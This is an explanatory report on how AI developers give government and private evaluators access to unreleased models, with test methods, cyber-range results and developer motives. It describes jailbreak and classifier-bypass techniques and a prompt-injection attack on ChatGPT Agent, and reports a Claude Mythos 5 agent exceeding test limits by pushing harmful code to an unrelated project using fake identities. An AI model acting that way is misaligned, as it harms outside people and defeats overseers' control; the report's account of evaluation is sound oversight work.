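# How AI Developers Engage with Government AI Safety Evaluators, and Why

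## Who tests frontier AI models, and on what authority

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, or developers, train such models: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test whether these models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or might escape human control. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work.

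Of these, only the AI Office is a regulator. AISI, CAISI and the private evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is an attempt to measure what a model can do, or will do, under set conditions. *Our First Year*, an account of AISI's work up to late 2024 by two of its leaders, Ilott and Leung, describes three methods. An automated benchmark is a set of hundreds of questions that gives a quick measure of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through a scenario with the model at length. In a human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial, people such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI's help, and researchers measure how much the help improves their performance. AISI combines the methods because no single test captures a model's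 risks.

A dangerous-capability test is meant to find the limit of what a model can do. AISI, for example, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers don't learn whether it could have written one, so they want a version with the safeguards off.

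In a safeguards test, the model's safeguards must be on. The tester assumes that the model has dangerous knowledge and tries to extract it. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the then-newest version of ChatGPT.

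An audit of company practice examines the company's conduct, which can't be established by prompting a chatbot, so the auditor needs access to documents and staff. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for bioweapons knowledge before release. An auditor would ask for the test records of the last few releases, compare their dates with the launch dates, and interview the staff who decided that the results were good enough. In 2026, several AI company leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House that include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

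None of this amounts to a licence. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. When a red team fails to break a safeguard, the result shows only that the safeguard held against that team for as long as it tried.

### AISI

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model of a technical government institute for AI safety to the UK's work. The US announced its own institute, also in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three institutes had a clear brief to work on the safety of advanced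 AI, and none had regulatory powers.

In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Most of the rest of the institute's brief stayed in place. Kyle still acknowledged in the letter that danger might come from the models themselves, without any malicious user, and AISI still lists research on alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and on control (how to oversee systems that do not).

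AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large by the standards of the field. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all and £360 million of government backing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes the institute as growing from dozens to "hundreds of staff". The staff counts probably differ partly because the sources include different roles. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges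 more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by October 2025.

The institute has money and staff but no legal power. In a 2025 written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan described its testing as "voluntary collaboration" with developers. In 2024 Ilott and Leung had welcomed a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, calling it a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In 2026 Britain still had no dedicated AI law. Narayan, by then the AI minister, said that year that the government would consider one if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). When he announced further protections that October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society,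 objected that the package contained no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### CAISI

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It began with $10 million and around a dozen staff, according to a 2024 count by Araujo and colleagues. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main job was largely unchanged, and that it would still evaluate models and serve as the industry's contact point in government.

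CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI's page on the NIST website is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI are successive names for the same organisation.

CAISI's mandate has moved further from AISI's than the names suggest. In March, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas: the adoption of AI across the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The current mandate includes unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by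 foreign governments. So the office that tests American models for danger is also responsible for promoting them. Outsiders could check whether the promotion affects the testing if they could read the results, but it is unclear whether CAISI will keep publishing them. In June 2026, US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

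CAISI has completed many evaluations on a small budget. It had finished more than 40 by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The New York Times put its funding for the year at about $10 million, and the think tank IFP put its operating budget at $15 million. Either figure is less than a fifth of what AISI gets. Evaluators from other federal agencies can join CAISI's tests, which helps its budget go somewhat further.

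No statute establishes CAISI, so a hostile administration could abolish it. Bills in Congress would write it into law. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would in effect let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and slightly more money. That would make the centre safer from politicians, but it would not require developers to hand over their models.

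### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which launched it in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding. Like AISI and CAISI, it evaluates models, but it also enforces the AI Act, which has come into force in phases since August 2024. The Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026.

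*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, all backed by fines, in the order the Office would normally use them. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other records. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through the developer's systems, including to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

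This does not amount to a requirement that every model pass a government test before release. The Office can use Article 92 when the documents it has received are insufficient, or when its scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Several European bodies, including the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency, want strong enforcement, but *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, treats the Office's future use of its powers as hard to predict.

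Staffing may be the tighter limit. Christoph says the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and that even fewer outside experts are qualified to evaluate them. He cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

### Private evaluators

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. Much of its work measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete without human help. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, specialises in tests for deception, which check whether a model will hide its aims or actions from the people overseeing it. Neither organisation is part of a government or has a public mandate. They can examine a company's unreleased models or internal records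 on whatever terms the company has agreed to. CAISI's mandate provides for voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as with developers.

| Body | What it is | What it may legally demand of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Research institute in the UK Cabinet Office | Nothing |
| CAISI | Centre within NIST, US Commerce Department | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | Documents and information; access to a model for evaluation, including source code; measures to reduce risk, up to withdrawal of the model |
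| METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluators | Private organisations | Only what a contract with the developer provides |

### Why testing needs consent

The need for permission comes partly from law and partly from where the model is physically kept. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or by sending requests from their own software. Before release, the public has no such access, so outsiders can't test the model without the developer's permission.

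Anyone can sign up to use a model after its release, and AISI regularly evaluates publicly available models. But these tests come too late to inform the decision to release the model. Testers also get the public version with its safeguards on, which works for testing the safeguards but is poorly suited to measuring the model's full abilities.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it or train the refusals out of it without telling the developer. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. In a 2025 letter, Kyle told AISI to test models "open or closed", and the open ones are plainly easier to test because evaluators can download them. Before publication, though,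 an open-weight developer controls access to its model like any other developer, and testers need its permission to evaluate the model early.

As a result, the US government can examine a published model from a Chinese competitor without contacting its developer, but it needs an American developer's voluntary cooperation to examine a model before launch. Britain's position is more precarious because it has no major developer of its own. Asked in October 2026 about AISI's access to American models, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

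Even a willing developer chooses what to share with evaluators and withholds some information. AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be true if companies explain their general methods but not the details.

Except where the EU's new powers apply, developers decide whether testers see an unreleased model, which version they get and how long they can test it. Developers therefore control most of the evidence about their own models. This can distort what the public learns even if they act in good faith. A company has good reason to invite testers if it expects a good result, and can cite a tight launch schedule if it expects a bad one. Readers of the published results cannot tell whether a test is missing because the company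 had something to hide or because there was no time to run it.

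## How governments get access to unreleased models

### From the Bletchley promise to the first test

Governments won their first promise of access to unreleased models at the Bletchley Park summit. On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies there to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the companies. According to the same document, governments and companies would work together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for abilities that could harm national security, safety or society.

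The companies accepted that governments have "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", which the UK Government presented as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their own models. The commitment was loose enough that a company could accept it and still disagree with the testers about which models to hand over and how early.

Disagreement surfaced within seven months. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reported on 28 May that the institute had failed to get access to some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the agreement at Bletchley was that developers "would submit new models" to the institute. That is firmer than the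 promise the government had announced, so a developer could withhold a model and still argue that it had kept its word.

The MPs called the lack of access a "major concern", Research Professional News reported, though they praised the team the institute had assembled. They wanted the next government to name any developer that refused access and publish its reasons for refusing. In January 2026, Narayan declined to say, in answer to a parliamentary question, whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it can test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Unless AISI or the company publishes something, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused access or both sides chose not to disclose a test.

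The first publicly known UK pre-deployment test came a few weeks after the MPs' report. Anthropic gave the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with the US institute under an agreement between the two governments.

### The US agreements

On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding sets out what each side intends to do and is usually not legally binding. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The parties would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements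 to the companies.

These arrangements continued after the administration and the agency's name changed. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST said it had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither announcement names Meta, although Meta took part at Bletchley. Also on 5 May, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on society's resilience.

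NIST has made some of the terms public. CAISI may test a model before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but that wording leaves open whether any developer is required to do so. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback.

NIST's announcements omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the deals. They don't include a minimum testing period, whether a developer must wait for the results before it launches, who may veto publication, or how either side can end the arrangement. Two companies on the same list of partners could be giving very different amounts of access.

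### The course of a test

AISI has been more open about its procedure. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote in its first year, describes a pilot approach and the conditions it would like developers to meet. Individual tests may fall short of what the paper describes.

AISI starts scoping an evaluation by looking for models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide, since more computing power tends to produce a more capable model. AISI acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems. It then works out how a given ability could lead to harm and designs the test around that pathway. For example, to test whether a model might help a novice, testers should use prompts that a novice would write, which they can take from recordings of real novices at work.

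Much of the work happens before the model arrives. Staff design the experiments, and reviewers approve the experiments and a draft of the report, including the kinds of headline claims that the results might support. Only details such as the final prompts have to wait for the model. Preparing early saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for testers to change their standards after seeing the results. To prevent leaks, AISI gives a code name to each main company and another to each pre-deployment exercise, and only staff on a named list get access.

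The developer then supplies the model. AISI wants both the version that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which tries to carry out any request because the developer has not trained it to refuse harmful ones. AISI also wants to be able to turn the external safety filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks.

Besides access to software, AISI asks for regular technical discussions, before and during the test, with the staff who know the model best. These staff can explain which prompting methods get the most out of the model and what safeguards the company plans for the launch. They can also share the company's internal results so that AISI can check its own against them.

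How deep the test goes depends on the time available. AISI's plan has three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored attempts to bring out abilities, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, and sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

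A worrying result at one tier of testing triggers the next tier. If the tiers run one after another, testing a model with worrying results could take more than a month. If a developer hands over its model ten days before launch, testers have time for little beyond the automated tests, and AISI warns against making strong claims based on those alone. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but someone would then have to show that the two models are similar enough.

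During the test, the staff try to bring out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. They vary the prompts, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and let it work through a problem in many steps. They tune this setup on separate tasks, because tuning it on the scored ones would inflate the result. Another AI model marks many of the answers against a rubric written by experts, and its marking is calibrated against human experts' scores.

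The testers usually run the model on the developer's systems, so the developer could record the test questions. It could then train its next model on them, perhaps without meaning to, and later scores would be less informative. AISI therefore wants guarantees that the developer will not log its tests.

AISI aims to report its findings privately to the developer before release, while the developer can still make changes. Deciding how much to share is hard because engineers need enough detail to fix a weakness, but AISI doesn't want to give away its full method, and some findings could be sensitive for national security. The developer decides how to respond, and may strengthen a filter, retrain the model, delay the launch or do nothing.

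After testing, AISI publishes results where commercial and security sensitivities allow, and developers describe outside tests in the safety reports that accompany their launches. In June 2026, Senator Budd asked about a possible order for CAISI to stop publishing. If CAISI received one, US readers may get less information.

### Flaws that developers repaired

The best evidence that private feedback leads to changes comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI through malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user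 had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI worked on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering changes and to others by retraining its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content.

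Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had got past its classifiers by adding notes to a prompt that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic fixed the vulnerability. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests, by disguising the exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic decided that patching this one method would not be enough, and restructured the safeguards. The testers had unusually broad access to the system, with models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and early safeguards, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

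These fixes are real, and some of them would probably not have happened without the government testers. But the companies chose which fixes to disclose, so outsiders can't tell what share of the reported flaws they fixed, or how many they judged not worth fixing before a launch.

Some weaknesses are also hard to fix. When the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, the US team got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. Even after a developer blocks a known jailbreak, a slight variation of it can still work. OpenAI now retests its models against attacks found in earlier rounds, and reported that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, resisted jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

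In summer 2026, AISI ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. An agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test, and used made-up identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic said that its security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed to the incident. Ticong reported that the company paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

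Anthropic later found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. AISI could not check the improvement before launch because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing that September.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's public evaluations in 2026 were mostly about hacking, and two of them show how much a test can reveal when a developer cooperates. The earlier one was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test AISI used.

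In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each challenge tests a narrow skill. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on each attempt at the harder challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level attempts. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

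A real attack needs many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step corporate attack described earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack the industrial part.

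AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more time and money might do better. But the ranges had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access to them, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

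The results were soon out of date. Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), and in May AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Whoever chooses the checkpoint has a large influence on the finding. If AISI had received only the earlier one, it would have kept reporting that no model had solved Cooling Tower.

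In the same post, AISI estimated how fast models were improving at hacking. It measured the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time by the hours human experts need for them. In February, it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to find its limit. The estimate is also rough because there were only six such tasks and few human timings for them.

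### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it.

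Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to obtain the password hash of the research section's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to take control. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained weaknesses planted for the attacker to find, Zero Energy had no planted route to the hash.

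| Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

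Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on any earlier range.

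The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they skipped a stage that a real attacker would normally have to get through. AISI plans to test starting from both outside and inside the network in the next version. The network also had no security team watching it, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

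However, AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, which seems fair given how many organisations have no one watching their network at night. But he didn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

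The result also matters for OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy tests the second ability almost directly, though on a simulated target.

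AISI tested versions of OpenAI's Astra models with the safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. It needed OpenAI's cooperation to do this because the public versions have those safeguards.

### The US framework for testing hacking ability

In Washington, Mythos Preview helped speed up a separate plan for early access. President Trump was due to sign an order on it in late May 2026 but called off the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of the text and worried about competition with China. He signed the order on 2 June. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order allows 30, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

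In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework centres on "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides with the help of classified tests after consulting other officials.

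If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defences, particularly in critical infrastructure. The order calls for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property to be protected throughout.

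The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. Press reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release. Anthropic, for instance, had given Mythos to a small group of technology and financial companies without releasing it to the public. Under the framework, the government could examine such a model before those companies received it. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the wording.

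Cooperation under the framework is voluntary. Trump's order expressly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-release approval. CAISI has no named role in the framework, although its designers had to consult several officials, including the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and planned to discuss it with companies at the White House on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests concern offensive hacking ability and that the government invites developers to take part. At the time, the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing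 framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help attackers and developers who wanted to train for them. The case is weaker for the rules about timing, confidentiality and who may take part. Unless those rules are published, outsiders can't judge whether a developer that says it followed the framework gave the government an afternoon or a month with its model.

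## Why developers agree to be tested

A developer that gives a government an unreleased model uses staff time on the test, shares some of its secrets and may learn of a problem a week before launch. Neither British nor American law requires this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published reasons for agreeing, mostly flattering ones such as better security and public trust. OpenAI's lobbying letters are better evidence of motive because in them the company told officials what it wanted in return. Outsiders have to infer the other motives from what the companies did.

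### Knowledge that companies lack

Developers often say that governments know things they don't. Microsoft announced its May 2026 agreements with CAISI and AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which describes the expertise needed for national security testing as "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason for signing with the US institute in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. He had sounded less keen that April, when he told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement" (quoted in Haven, 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*).

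Knowledge of nuclear weapons is the best example of expertise that a company can't get by itself. Much of it is secret, so a company's own staff may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's answer reveals something dangerous or repeats a textbook. Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier.

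The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but it also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

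Anthropic could hardly have built this without the government, so its stated motive is believable here. The motive is less obvious for hacking and for safeguards, where developers employ their own experts, but government testers have found problems there too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on the company's biological safeguards, and AISI still found over a dozen weaknesses in them. By the end of that work, getting past the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and an attacker developing them would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

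Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, to get this kind of help, the company gave the testers its safeguard designs, its records of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the classifiers' scores, and was in touch with them daily at critical times. A company would have had little reason to do all this if it only wanted a government's name in its launch announcement.

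In return for its cooperation, OpenAI wanted information from the government as well as testing. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), then its vice president for global affairs, sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. He asked the government to give American AI companies classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and Chinese economic espionage. This would let a company learn who was trying to misuse or steal its model while the government learned what the model could do.

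### Outside confirmation

Few people outside a company can check its statement that a model is safe. AISI argued in its first year that outside tests are often more credible because the testers have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. OpenAI made a similar point in its 2025 post, which listed accountability and trust among the benefits of outside testing. It also said the work was increasing AI adoption, which is a commercial motive.

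Developers use their testers' names in public. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments has an entry on external evaluations that lists AISI, CAISI and METR but gives no results. A reader unfamiliar with the subject could easily assume from the names that the models passed some test.

Some commentators suspect that this is the main attraction. In the TechRadar article *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, Schwartz suggested that OpenAI offered early access in 2024 because it wanted a government "stamp of approval" before its rivals got one. That is a journalist's inference, and OpenAI has not described its motive that way. AISI doesn't endorse models as safe, but a developer can still benefit if testing looks like an endorsement.

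A good reputation for safety may also help a company attract talented staff and customers, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They cited surveys in which most people were worried about AI. Their paper was about safety research, but the same reasoning would apply to testing.

### A say in the rules

OpenAI has been unusually frank about wanting testing to replace some regulation. Under Lehane's 2025 proposals, companies would give the government access to their models in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills he counted in state legislatures that year. The Commerce Department would run the voluntary programme, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute, and participants would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed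 in 2024. He acknowledged that only Congress could override state law. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* also linked the plan to OpenAI's wish to avoid "EU style laws" in the states.

In August 2025 OpenAI took the same idea directly to California. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both, so under its proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

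OpenAI supports some AI regulation. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane (2026) supported legal requirements for independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He still wanted CAISI at the centre of federal testing and the states kept out of highly technical reviews. He also complained that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and asked for a consistent process. OpenAI seems to want a single national set of rules and a tester it has worked with since 2024.

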